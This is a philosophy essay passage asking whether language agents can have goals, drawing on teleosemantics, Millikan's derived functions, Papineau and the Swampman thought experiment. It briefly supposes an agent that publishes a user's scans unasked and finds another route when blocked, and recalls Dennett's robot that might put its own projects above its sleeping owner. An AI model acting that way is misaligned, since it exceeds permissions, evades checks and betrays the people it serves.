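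Schroeder separately proposes how new desires arise. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, its mother's presence regularly goes with both, and in time the baby comes to want her presence for its own sake. Something similar may have happened to the collector if a grandmother she loved kept timetables around the house. That would give her desire a learning history, but the history would explain how she came to have the desire and would not be part of what makes it a desire. On Schroeder's definition, she would want timetables just as much if a head injury had caused the desire.

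In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) identifies a desire with the reward system's prediction that the desired thing will be rewarding. This revises the theory as Schroeder later developed it with Nomy Arpaly, in which the reward system treats the desired thing as a reward when it arrives. Most desires would involve some learning on Pober's view, because predictions usually depend on experience, but a prediction of reward would be a desire however the brain arrived at it.

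Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, so, as with water, people can recognise it without knowing its underlying nature. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Three Faces of Desire* questions his inference that, because a reward is something one desires, a scientific theory of reward should also reveal what desire is. The reviewer points out that people ordinarily call something a reward only when someone has deserved it or consciously worked for it, whereas learning theorists use the word for anything that reinforces behaviour. If the two uses differ, a theory of reinforcement may not be a theory of desire.

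### Desires with a job to do

The past does matter in the version of the action theory that Millikan and David Papineau developed. They hold that desires have the function of producing action, even when they fail to produce it. This accounts for Stampe's tennis player, whose belief about the serve causes a double fault, because causing double faults isn't the belief's function. It also allows the collector to go on wanting timetables while she is too depressed to get out of bed, much as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping.

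Millikan and Papineau hold that functions come from selection, so on their view the collector needs a suitable past, though nobody has to check that she has one. The selection history of the mechanism that forms her desires could meet this requirement. Whether that history is enough to make her desire a desire *for timetables* is a question for teleosemantics, which Millikan's account of derived functions is meant to answer.

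The historical requirement here depends on which theory of functions one accepts. Someone who prefers the systemic theory could ignore the past and still agree that desires have the function of producing action.

The critics are therefore right that most theories of human desire don't require a desire to have a particular history. Millikan does require one, but she requires it of the collector as well as of machines, so this doesn't show that she treats machines unfairly. Still, a philosopher who requires a history is taking a side in a dispute about human desire, and can't present the requirement as something everyone accepts.

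### What the PhilPapers survey measured

One survey result may make the historical view seem more popular than this. PhilPapers' *Grounds of intentionality* reports 717 philosophers' answers to a 2020 survey question on what makes a mental state be about something. Respondents could accept more than one answer.

| Answer | Rough meaning | Accept or lean towards | This answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
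| Causal/teleological | Causes or functions make a state about something | 34.7% | 29.8% |
| Interpretational | It depends on how an interpreter would make sense of the creature | 15.1% | 12.1% |
| Primitive | Nothing more basic explains it | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Phenomenal | It comes from conscious experience | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| Inferential | It comes from the state's role in reasoning | 9.5% | 6.7% |

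A further 14.6% were undecided, and 3.6% found the question too unclear to answer. The organisers had invited 7,685 academic philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. Most respondents could choose whether to answer this question, so the 717 who answered it partly selected themselves.

The question is about intentionality, not desire. Suppose a collector wants a 1936 timetable, believes that it has a green cover and fears that someone else will buy it. These states are all about the same timetable, so being about it can't be what makes one of them a desire. A philosopher could choose the causal/teleological answer and still hold that desires are simply dispositions to act.

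That answer also combines views that disagree about history, since it could be chosen by supporters of both Fodor's causal account, which doesn't require selection, and Millikan's, which does. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, accept the common complaint that the survey's options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Another question came closer to desire by asking about the nature of propositional attitudes, which include beliefs and desires, but none of its options mentioned history. Representational views received 46.5%, dispositional views 31.5% and phenomenal views 6.9%, while 3.5% said that there are no such attitudes.

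The result is still relevant to the charge of a double standard. If a desire must have content, and content requires selection, then the collector's desire requires selection even if the theory of desire has no such condition. At most about a third of the respondents accept that content requires selection, and probably fewer, since some of them presumably had an account like Fodor's in mind, which doesn't require it.

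### The same conditions for a language agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply much the same theories to language agents in *AI Wellbeing* and conclude that, on most of them, such agents can have desires. Their main example is a character in the simulated town whose initial description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program gave the language model this aim and a summary of the character's important memories, and the model wrote a plan. The character then met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the party.

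The character seems to meet Fodor's conditions. A sentence about the party has content, having it in memory affects what the character does, and the character then behaves like someone who wants something and takes steps to get it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that the agents' "language of thought is English". If that is right, dispositional and interpretationist theories should be no harder to satisfy, because a character who meets Fodor's conditions will also tend to act on its beliefs and desires. Lewis's functionalism gives the same result, since the designers made these sentences work the way desires do according to the platitudes. The earlier version of *AI Wellbeing* even finds something like Scanlon's directed attention, because the characters consult their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserves notice.

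The claim about content is the weakest step. An English sentence in a text file means something to an English reader, but so does a shopping list, which has no desires. Fodor held that artifacts have meaning only because people give it to them, so he probably would not have counted the file as a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could fall back on the dispositional and interpretationist theories, which require only that the character reliably do what someone who wanted a party would do.

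### Failing for reasons other than history

A theory of desire that doesn't require a particular history can still exclude machines. If desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, and pleasure has to be conscious, then a machine without consciousness has no desires, even if it plans carefully. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could want to do her duty without taking any pleasure in it. They also think that people could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires before working out whether the aliens were conscious. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut signals the arrival of sugar or fat to deep parts of the brain. If so, a theory could require pleasure without requiring consciousness.

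Schroeder's theory raises a different problem. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before people use it, so getting what it supposedly wants doesn't reinforce anything in them. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models do learn from examples within a conversation, and a language agent can also write itself notes, but neither is obviously reward-driven learning. An agent might then have desires during training and lose them when it is released, which is odd enough to count somewhat against the theory.

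The most widely held theory, the one about dispositions to act, raises the most practical question, which is whether a model's dispositions are stable enough. Goldstein and Levinstein are much more tentative here than *AI Wellbeing*, partly because they consider language models and chatbots as well as agents with their own memory files. They find some encouraging evidence in economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they break a large task into smaller ones, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the tests fail.

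On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these agents' goals and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. An agent's behaviour may also come from a patchwork of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. Instability worries them most. A slight change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the system as pursuing a single end by various means. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess really wants to win and has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Another is that all the different outputs serve a constant aim, such as pleasing the user. Goldstein and Levinstein think both replies deserve further work and leave the question open.

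Some of these worries are weaker than others when applied to people. The nurse can want to meet her targets even though her hospital set them. A craving for chips that passes in ten minutes is still a desire, so an agent's forgetting between sessions isn't a good reason to deny that it wants something during one.

Instability is a better reason, since anyone would doubt the collector's enthusiasm if it disappeared whenever a dealer said "railway guide" instead of "timetable". But people's preferences also depend on how someone asks about them. In a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, each worth about $4 on average but with different possible gains and losses. People often chose one bet and then offered to pay more to play the other. The bets were so close in value that a small influence could tip the choice, so this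 doesn't show that people and language models are equally unstable. Still, a fair test has to set the same limit on instability for both. Experiments on models' preferences can then help to establish which systems stay within it.

*Desire homuncularism* offers a further reason for doubt, unrelated to ancestry. It develops Dennett's late suggestion that a mind that really cares about something must be made of parts that care in simpler ways. A company can replace an employee and go on pursuing profit as before, but a volunteer club's aims shift when it gains or loses members, because those aims come from what the members want. On this view, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo resembles the company, and language models may too. The requirement concerns how a system works, so a machine with the right organisation could meet it.

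Philosophers have a similar dispute about which desires matter to a creature's welfare. Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on every radio he came across, though he saw nothing good in doing so. Many philosophers deny that satisfying this urge would do him any good, so they distinguish genuine desires from compulsions. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* warns that if genuine desires must involve conscious experience, machines without consciousness could have desires that don't count towards their welfare. But on the two theories it prefers, any AI system that can have desires can have genuine ones.

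Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recognise that someone could treat their conclusion as evidence against the theories it rests on. Philosophers developed these theories with people in mind, so if they imply that a character in a simulated town wants a party, they may have left out a condition that people always happen to meet. A selection history could be that condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that any extra condition needs a good motivation of its own and must not have absurd consequences elsewhere. The collector's case shows how hard it could be for a condition about history to meet these requirements. If the character can't want a party unless something selected that particular goal, then by the same rule the collector doesn't want her timetables.

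## What teleosemantics requires of a single goal, human or artificial

Teleosemantics does not apply that rule to the collector. On Millikan's theory, it is enough that selection favoured the machinery in her brain that forms desires, and that this machinery produced her desire in roughly the usual way.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, quotes Justin Garson's complaint that teleosemantics might explain how frogs represent flies, but not how animals represent microwave ovens or celebrities, because no mechanism evolved to respond to either. If that were right, most of what adults want would fail the historical condition. Roloff answers with distinctions that Millikan drew in 1984 and that philosophers have often overlooked.

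### From chameleons to sea otters

The heart's function of pumping blood, which is the same every day, is a direct proper function. Only things that descend from earlier ones by copying have such functions. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, adds that those earlier things must have beaten actual competitors.

Selection favoured the machinery that moves pigment in a chameleon's skin because it made the skin match whatever was underneath, so the right colour varies with the surroundings. (Millikan takes the machinery's job to be camouflage, though the colours may also be signals to other chameleons.) The machinery therefore has a relational proper function, which is to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else. An adding machine similarly has one job, which is to give the sum of whatever numbers are entered. A list of separate jobs, such as giving 10 for 7 and 3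 and 138 for 59 and 79, would omit what they have in common.

A chameleon's pigment machinery has the relational function of matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on. When the chameleon climbs onto a brown branch, the machinery gains the function of turning the skin brown, and it loses that function when the chameleon moves to a leaf. Millikan calls this more specific function an adapted proper function. It is the relational function applied to the present circumstances, so the machinery can have it even if no chameleon has sat on that shade of brown before.

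The brown skin also has a function, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. It gets this function from the machinery that produced it, which selection favoured for hiding chameleons by matching them to their background, even though selection never favoured that particular patch of brown. This is a derived proper function. Millikan's other well-known example is the honeybee's dance, which shows the other bees which way to fly for nectar. A bee may find nectar in a direction where none of her ancestors found any, and so perform a dance that no bee in her line has performed before. The dance still has the function of sending the others that way.

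Learning gives the same result. A baby sea otter learns what to eat from its mother, and Millikan supposes that the mechanism responsible has the function of getting the baby to eat whatever its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the mechanism produces a state in the baby whose derived function is to get it to collect and eat sea urchins. In a baby whose mother eats abalone, the state's derived function is to get it to collect and eat abalone. Millikan thinks that mechanisms for learning by trial and error, imitation or reasoning can produce new desires in this way, and that explicit human purposes have derived functions too.

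Garson accepts that derived functions would solve his problem but finds them cumbersome, because the theory first denies functions to anything that wasn't copied and then adds a second kind of function to readmit some of those things. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the theory, because anyone who accepts that the pigment machinery has the function of matching the background already accepts that it should turn the skin brown on a brown branch. That seems right, and it means that a supporter of Millikan's theory can't drop derived functions when a machine turns out to have them.

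### A function for wanting timetables

Roloff sets out the conditions precisely. In paraphrase, a product has $F_2$ as a derived proper function if and only if:

1. The mechanism that made the product has both $F_1$ and $F_2$ as proper functions.
2. The mechanism performs $F_2$ by first performing $F_1$.
3. The mechanism made the product in a way that approximates, "in some undefined degree", the way such mechanisms performed $F_1$ when they succeeded in the past.

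Condition 2 stops a product from inheriting everything its producer does. A duck's feathers, for example, keep it warm and keep it afloat, but they don't do either by doing the other.

To apply this to the collector, we have to assume something about why selection favoured the mechanisms that form human desires, because nobody knows the reason in detail. Suppose Schroeder is right that people come to want what regularly accompanies things they already want, and that the collector's grandmother had a house full of timetables. The derivation then goes as follows.

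1. The machinery has the relational function of forming a state linked to whatever has regularly accompanied things she wants. This is $F_1$.
2. By forming that state, the machinery has the further function of getting her to seek the thing out. This is $F_2$.
3. In her case the thing is timetables, so the machinery has the adapted function of forming a state linked to timetables and thereby getting her to seek them out.
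4. Her brain formed the state in roughly the usual way.
5. The state therefore has the derived function of getting her to seek out timetables.

None of these steps requires that any of her ancestors saw a timetable, that timetables are good for her, or that anyone has rewarded her for buying one.

The assumption in the first step matters, though. If selection favoured the machinery because people with unusual pursuits won respect, someone might argue that she really wants respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary case from Paul Pietroski that illustrates this difficulty. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy it, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for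 that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, and no kimu wants to see red. Pietroski points out that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there.

Millikan accepts this consequence, but it is hard to believe about the kimu and would be harder to believe about the collector, who can say what she wants. So it is easier to show that a new desire has some derived function than to show which function it has, and the same will be true of machines.

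### Papineau's and Neander's versions

Papineau's theory looks stricter than Millikan's because it applies directly to whole desires. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect its biological purpose is to produce. A desire for food is for food because selection favoured that desire for getting people fed. The encyclopedia's test case is a desire to dance around a magnolia tree when the stars are bright, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted this. The first person who did would have a desire with no history of selection and therefore, on a literal reading of the theory, no content. The theory also has trouble with a desire for rain tomorrow, since no such desire ever made it rain.

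Papineau has two ways to avoid this result. He writes that selection favoured the desire "or, more precisely, the ability to form that type of desire", which could move the requirement from the desire to the mechanism that forms it. He could also say that concepts get their content from their role in older beliefs and desires, and that people then combine those concepts in new ways. According to the encyclopedia, this second answer may be ad hoc, because it is unclear why the belief that there is food in the fridge should get its content as a whole while an unusual desire gets its content from its parts. Either answer would allow the collector to want timetables. Either could also allow a machine to have a new goal if its mechanisms or concepts already had functions, because an instruction that nobody has given before usually consists of familiar words.

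Neander's theory covers much less. On her account, a state of the visual system represents red, roughly, if selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to red. This covers the collector seeing a green cover, but not her wanting the timetable. To cover desires, the theory would need an account of how complex thoughts develop from perceptual ones. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose own theory covers only innate representations, thought that a teleological account of human beliefs and desires would face "appalling difficulties". A critic who cited Neander against machine goals would be using a theory of perception that doesn't yet explain human goals either.

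### An instruction that nobody has given before

Suppose the collector scans her timetables and asks a language agent to rank them by their slowest train. Nothing like this came up in its training. The agent reads the scans, works out the speeds, notices that two pages are out of order, fixes them and writes the list.

Suppose also that its developers trained it on thousands of other tasks with varied instructions, rewarding it only when it brought about what the instruction described. If this kind of training gives functions to the mechanisms it shapes, then whatever in the agent turns instructions into behaviour has a relational function, and the agent's new goal can inherit a function as the collector's desire did.

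| Case | Relational function of the mechanism | Present circumstances | Derived function of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Hide the animal by matching its skin to the background | A brown branch | The brown skin is for hiding it there |
| Sea otter | Get the baby to eat what its mother eats | A mother who eats sea urchins | The baby's new state is for getting it to eat sea urchins |
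| Collector | Get her to seek what has accompanied things she wants | A grandmother's timetables | Her new state is for getting her to seek timetables |
| Language agent | Bring about what an instruction describes | A request to rank timetables | The agent's new state is for getting the ranking done |

The derived function belongs to the state that the agent forms, not to the words of the request. The collector wrote those words, so their function comes from her purposes. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has content, since it may combine a language model with memory files, tools and other programs. The part could be the model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system or an extended cycle of tool use. Roloff's conditions narrow the choice to items that the selected mechanism produced. A plan that the agent writes for itself could qualify. In the simulated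 town, the designers wrote the aim of holding a party, so the plan that the model wrote in response is a better candidate than the aim.

The function a new goal inherits depends on what training selected for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* holds that a purely pretrained model has the task of predicting the most probable next word, while training on human feedback can give a model tasks such as producing true answers. If the collector made her request to a purely pretrained model, the states it formed would inherit the function of producing a likely continuation of her text. The model might still produce a ranked list, but those states wouldn't have the function of ranking correctly. Later training can change the function that such states inherit. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models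 to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy.

If training gives no functions to anything, the agent's new goal can't inherit one, because, as Roloff notes, the products of a mechanism with no proper function have no derived functions. In that case, even the agent's most thoroughly trained habits, such as replying in the language of the question, have no selected function. A critic can consistently hold that training gives no functions. But a critic who accepts that training gives functions to the agent's mechanisms, and still demands separate selection of the new goal, holds the machine to a stricter standard than teleosemantics sets for people.

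Philosophers disagree about whether training gives functions to a machine's parts. Goldstein and Levinstein think it does, because optimisation creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it, even if the changes aren't random. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, as a form of selection. A more serious worry is that Millikan's definition involves copies and competitors, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one network. Garson's broader theory allows things to gain functions by persisting without being copies, but only if others in the same population do not persist. Reinforcement learning fits this pattern better, since a model tries different responses and training strengthens the successful ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept training as selection, but they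 rely mainly on fine-tuning. They are more tentative about pretraining, for which their best cases are models that learned to track a game board while predicting legal moves. They do not claim that any of these models has a mind. The ICML paper and Cojocariu object mainly that training selects for the right words and not for contact with the world.

### Whether derived functions are too easy to get

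A thermostat's function is to bring a room to whatever temperature its dial is set to. If the dial is set to 19 degrees and the room is at 16, the closed switch that turns on the heating has the derived function of warming the room to 19. If a derived function were enough for having a goal, the switch would have a goal, and so would a chameleon's brown skin.

A derived function may still be necessary for a goal, but the thermostat shows that it isn't sufficient. In Millikan's theory, content also depends on how other parts of a system use a state, and a theory of desire may add requirements about planning or reward. The thermostat also shows that the historical condition does little by itself to rule out goals in a trained system.

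The words "in some undefined degree" make the condition looser still. Garson and Papineau discuss drugs such as nicotine and amphetamines, which make the brain release dopamine, its learning signal, whether or not there is a reward. This strengthens the connections that led to taking the drug. Garson and Papineau deny that the strengthened connections get derived functions from the normal learning system. Roloff says they do, because dopamine strengthens the connections in the usual way and only the cause of its release is abnormal.

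Millikan had good reason to be lenient, because her theory has to allow for false beliefs, and a mechanism that forms a false belief hasn't worked quite as it did in its past successes. Desires presumably need similar leniency. A critic could exclude the agent's unusual goal by tightening the condition, perhaps to require circumstances very close to those of the agent's training. But this would probably exclude the collector's desire too, because her circumstances are very different from those in which selection shaped the human brain.

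Under this condition, a state that arises by accident, without any mechanism that has a function, has no derived function, which is why Swampman is a problem for the theory. The first appearance of a new trait has no function either, unless an older mechanism produced it while performing its own function. These exclusions don't apply to the states that a trained agent forms in response to a request, so a critic who accepts that training is selection needs another reason to deny that the agent has goals.

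One possible reason is that a person's purposes differ in kind from biological functions. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) accepts that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly both have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful only because of this. It argues that a person's intentions are purposeful in a proximate sense and the neural mechanisms in an ultimate sense. Hunger, for example, is a proximate explanation of why a bird goes to a feeder, and the advantage eating gave its ancestors is an ultimate one. If the paper is right, the derivation for the collector leaves out part of what makes her search purposeful. We would then also need to know whether anything in the agent plays the role that her intentions play, and we couldn't learn that from its selection history.

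### Functions that come from designers and users

AI systems are artifacts, and artifacts ordinarily get their functions from people. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody made it for that. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* calls the functions that an AI system gets from its design, deployment or use "deployment functions". The paper argues that a component with such a function can malfunction and misrepresent things, but accepts that this is also true of components with functions based on selection. It prefers deployment functions because they suit the work of researchers who look inside AI models. These researchers typically want to know how a component helps with the tasks that people use the model for now, which may differ from the tasks that shaped it in training.

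If we extended this account from representations to goals, the agent's goal of ranking the timetables could have a function immediately, because the collector is using the agent to rank them. The rule for machines is therefore different from the rule for people, but in this case it is easier to satisfy.

Being an artifact doesn't seem enough to justify a separate rule. Millikan covers artifacts and people with one theory, since she derives the functions of artifacts from the human purposes behind them, and those purposes from selected mechanisms. A thing can also get functions from several sources. A sheepdog can get them from the breeders who selected it for herding, from a farmer who uses it to guard the yard, and from its own learning, as when it learns to go after the biscuit tin. Similarly, the fact that people made a system is a reason to think their intentions can give it functions,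 but no reason to doubt that training can too.

A rule based only on what people want from a system also has trouble with goals that nobody wanted. Suppose that while ranking the timetables, the agent starts uploading the scans to a public website because its training had rewarded sharing results, and that it finds another way when the first upload is blocked. Nobody designed, deployed or used it to do this, so on deployment functions alone the uploading is only a malfunction. But the agent's next step would be easier to predict on the assumption that it has the goal of publishing the scans. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* itself lists predicting failures among the researchers' aims. Some failures may well come from a difference between what training favoured and what people now want, and these would be harder to predict without considering the training.

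The rule is much harder for machines to satisfy if designers must also understand the components. According to the same paper, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks get no functions from human intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what those components do. In reply, the paper cites the Roman builders, who didn't know about the minerals in their concrete either. Even if Hurshman is right, the components could still get functions from training.

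Someone might reject that possibility by insisting that an artifact's functions can come only from intentions. The agent's internal states would then have no functions, because the agent has makers who don't understand it. The collector's parents didn't understand how her brain would form desires either, but nobody thinks her desires lack a function for that reason, since selection can supply one. Anyone who holds this view about machines has to explain why having a maker would stop training from supplying functions, when having a breeder doesn't stop a sheepdog's learning from supplying them.

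## Thought experiments about minds without a selection history

The collector's desire and the language agent's goal both get their functions from a mechanism with a suitable past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a man with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp and moves into Davidson's house. He seems to recognise Davidson's friends and writes what look like philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from the original.

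Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. He based this on Swampman's lack of a personal past rather than on evolution. He held that a person's thoughts are about things because of her past dealings with the world, and Swampman has had none. Swampman can't recognise a friend he has never met, and he didn't learn the word "house" around houses. Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. Two people's skin could be in the same condition, yet only one of them has sunburn if the sun caused only one of the burns. He added that an accidental or artificial creature could think once it had acquired the right sort of history.

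Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. She also denied that it had beliefs and hopes, but her reason was that it had no evolutionary history. In *On Swampkinds*, part of a 1996 symposium on Swampman in the journal *Mind and Language*, she distinguished her concern from Davidson's. The difference matters for machines because a robot that had spent years among houses and people might satisfy Davidson even if no selection process had shaped it, while Millikan would still ask what its parts were for.

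### Whether Swampman wants a drink

Suppose Swampman reaches Davidson's kitchen thirsty, finds the kettle broken and boils some water in a saucepan. If Davidson had done this, everyone would say he wanted tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find it highly counterintuitive to deny that Swampman has such states. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* puts their case with the question "If you tickle him, does he not laugh?", adapted from Shylock's speech in Shakespeare.

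The objection works best for simple desires, such as wanting tea, that don't involve particular people or past events. Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding, because he wasn't there, and the woman he seems to miss isn't his wife.

Denying that he wants tea is even harder if he is conscious. Many philosophers think that what someone feels at any moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman feels thirst, because Davidson would have felt it in the same state. The encyclopedia makes the point with colour. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that is a state about something. Some defenders of teleosemantics, including Dretske, avoid this result by adopting theories of consciousness on which Swampman is not conscious.

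Neander and Dretske also tried to explain the intuition away. Neander argued that in nature, anything as intricate as an eye comes from a process of design, in a broad sense that includes natural selection. People therefore get used to inferring a function from the appearance of design, and the habit misleads them about imaginary cases. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car, except that the "fuel gauge" doesn't respond to the fuel. The gauge isn't broken, because nobody made it to measure anything, though people are tempted to call it broken. That seems right about the gauge, but it is less convincing about Swampman's thirst, which gets him a drink, whereas the gauge does nothing useful. And even if Neander is right about the habit, it needn't mislead anyone about a trained agent, which did come from a process of design.

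Millikan's own reply relies on her account of real kinds. A group is a real kind if people can learn about some members by examining others, for a good reason and not by luck. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one because frogs descend from other frogs. Davidson and Swampman form a real kind because their insides are the same, and Davidson and the reader form another because they belong to the same species. But no real kind narrower than "physical object" includes all three. If humans salivate, then Davidson probably does, and if Davidson does, so does his replica. Yet Swampman's only connection with humans in general is his resemblance to one of them, so Millikan argues that human psychology doesn't apply to him. On her view, he isn't even tall or short, because those words compare a person with a group and he has none, and thinking is not a function of his brain.

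Millikan's argument is ingenious, but it seems to prove less than she wants. A doctor could treat Swampman's headache with aspirin as long as she knew that he was an exact replica of some human being. A friend could likewise predict that he would look for a saucepan. Perhaps a science of human beings shouldn't include him, but it doesn't obviously follow that he didn't want the tea.

### Water and hidden natures

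Neander, Millikan and Papineau have all defended a further reply, which compares mental states with water. People identified water by its being clear, tasteless and drinkable long before chemists found that it is H₂O. If another liquid, XYZ, looked and tasted the same but had a different composition, someone in 1700 would have called it water and been wrong, as the encyclopedia explains. Similarly, people identify desires by their effects, but a certain history may be what makes them desires. Swampman's "desire" for tea would then pass every ordinary test for a desire without being one.

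People can recognise water, or a friend's desire for coffee, without checking its hidden nature. Observers should likewise be able to credit a machine with a goal without reading its training records, as long as there is reason to think it had some suitable training.

The comparison shows that a hidden history could be essential to desire, but it doesn't establish the constitutive claim. Chemists went further with H₂O and showed that the structure of its molecules explains how water behaves. Swampman has no selection history that could explain why he reaches for the saucepan. Whatever makes him do so is something he shares with Davidson.

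Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, concedes that we learn nothing about the physical make-up behind a state's effects by classifying the state by its history. But he suggests that history can still be informative, as when someone uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel and its quirks are easier to understand if we know it began as a bicycle. A chance replica of the bicycle would have exactly the same quirks, however, so the example supports using history as evidence of what a thing is like much better than it supports treating history as part of what makes it that kind of thing.

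A better defence builds on Millikan's point about kinds. Common descent explains why tigers everywhere have stripes, which nothing inside a single tiger can explain. Selection might similarly explain why so many animals have states that track their surroundings and guide what they do, even though selection isn't what moves any particular animal to act. Papineau has since taken this line, and now holds that Swampman would represent nothing. This gives the constitutive claim real support, but whether it is enough depends on whether the nature of a desire must explain why desires everywhere are alike, or why a particular desire leads someone to get a drink.

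### An implant that nobody made

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that people care about what their mental states do, not where they came from. As Papineau reports the argument, they imagine surgeons who use silicon implants to help patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. A patient who recovered would hardly complain about the implant's origin. A teleosemanticist could answer that the implant has a kind of history, through the beliefs and desires of the technicians who designed it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson therefore change the case so that stray molecules in the laboratory form a perfect replica of the implant overnight by chance, and the surgeon uses the replica by mistake. The patient would still have no reason to complain about where the implant came from.

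Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student, raised a similar worry by asking Papineau whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. Papineau first thought he could say no, because they might be conscious. But most people who eat pork believe that pigs are conscious too. They think killing people is different because people have plans, relationships and projects, and Swamppeople would have none of these if they had no beliefs or desires.

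Papineau's answer separates the role that desires play from whatever fills that role. People care about the role. A traveller dying of thirst would drink XYZ at an oasis, and nobody would take this as evidence that water isn't H₂O. According to teleosemantics, as Papineau then understood it, only states with selection histories fill the role of desire in the actual world. Something else could fill it in an imaginary world, and people there would care about that. The theory did not necessarily deny that Swampman wants tea. That depended on whether the word "desire", applied to imaginary worlds, refers to the states that fill the role here or the states that would fill it there.

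This defence works only because Swamppeople don't exist. Papineau accepts that a few actual exceptions might be explained away, but that many actual Swamppeople would mean selected states weren't what filled the role. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, therefore bases the objection on actual organisms.

Machines are real as well, so a critic can't dismiss them as imaginary. Suppose the critic says that training isn't a form of selection, so language agents have no selection history. If many of these agents nevertheless plan, persist and change course much as people do when they want something, then on Papineau's 2001 account they are evidence against the theory, and the critic can't use the theory to settle in advance that they have no goals.

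### Keeping functions and dropping the past

Some philosophers would rather revise teleosemantics than deny that Swampman can represent things. They still explain representation by functions, but they base those functions on present facts instead of selection history. Hundertmark's *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) examines two such theories. Timothy Schroeder, who also holds that desires drive reward-based learning, argues that things get functions from systems that regulate them, as the body regulates its temperature. A state in a toad's brain represents prey if some system regulates it so that it matches the presence of prey. On Bence Nanay's theory, a part's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. A failing heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help. Swampman could have functions on either theory.

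Both theories depend on what a system is disposed to do, and Hundertmark finds a dilemma in this. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, although it won't dissolve when dropped in water. To allow for such cases, Hundertmark defines dispositions roughly as follows.

An object is disposed to do $M$ in circumstances $C$ if and only if an object with the same relevant properties would do $M$ in $C$ under standard conditions.

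Suppose the power fails while Swampman is in the kitchen. One of his brain states seems to represent a cup on the table, but a friend has moved the cup. On Schroeder's theory, the state represents the cup only if his visual system would correct it when it was wrong, and in the dark it wouldn't. If the darkness counts among the relevant properties, the state represents nothing until the lights come back on. The same would be true of Davidson, which is absurd.

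Defenders of the theory could say instead that his visual system would correct the mistake under standard conditions, with the lights on. But they would then have to explain why light is the standard condition for an eye. The natural answer is that selection favoured eyes for what they do in the light, but that brings history back, and the theory again implies that Swampman has no mental states. Millikan had already raised a version of this problem, pointing out that people at a magicians' convention are still in normal conditions for human life, although these aren't good conditions for finding out where the rabbit is. Swampman's case is harder, because he has no group or past from which to work out what is normal for him.

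The second half of the dilemma is easier to resist. Salt dissolves in water under standard conditions too, and nobody supposes that selection made those conditions standard. Hundertmark claims only that selection is the most plausible source of the standard in the case of minds. A defender of Schroeder could try to define good conditions for an eye as those in which it helps its owner get around, whatever the eye's origin. Still, the dilemma supports the constitutive claim better than the comparison with water does, because it identifies something history could provide, a standard for good conditions, and shows how hard it is to get that standard without history.

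### A robot that guards a sleeper

In the same essay as the coin detector, Dennett describes a machine whose history begins with somebody else's purposes. Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She can sleep in a capsule until then, but the capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years. She could install it in one well-chosen place, but the supplies there might run out, or someone might build a road through the site. So she puts the capsule inside a robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger.

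The sleeper won't be awake to give her robot instructions, so it has to make its own plans. Other sleepers will have robots competing for the same fuel, and hers will need to judge when to cooperate with them and when to run. After two centuries it may have projects she never thought of, and it may even put some of them ahead of keeping her alive.

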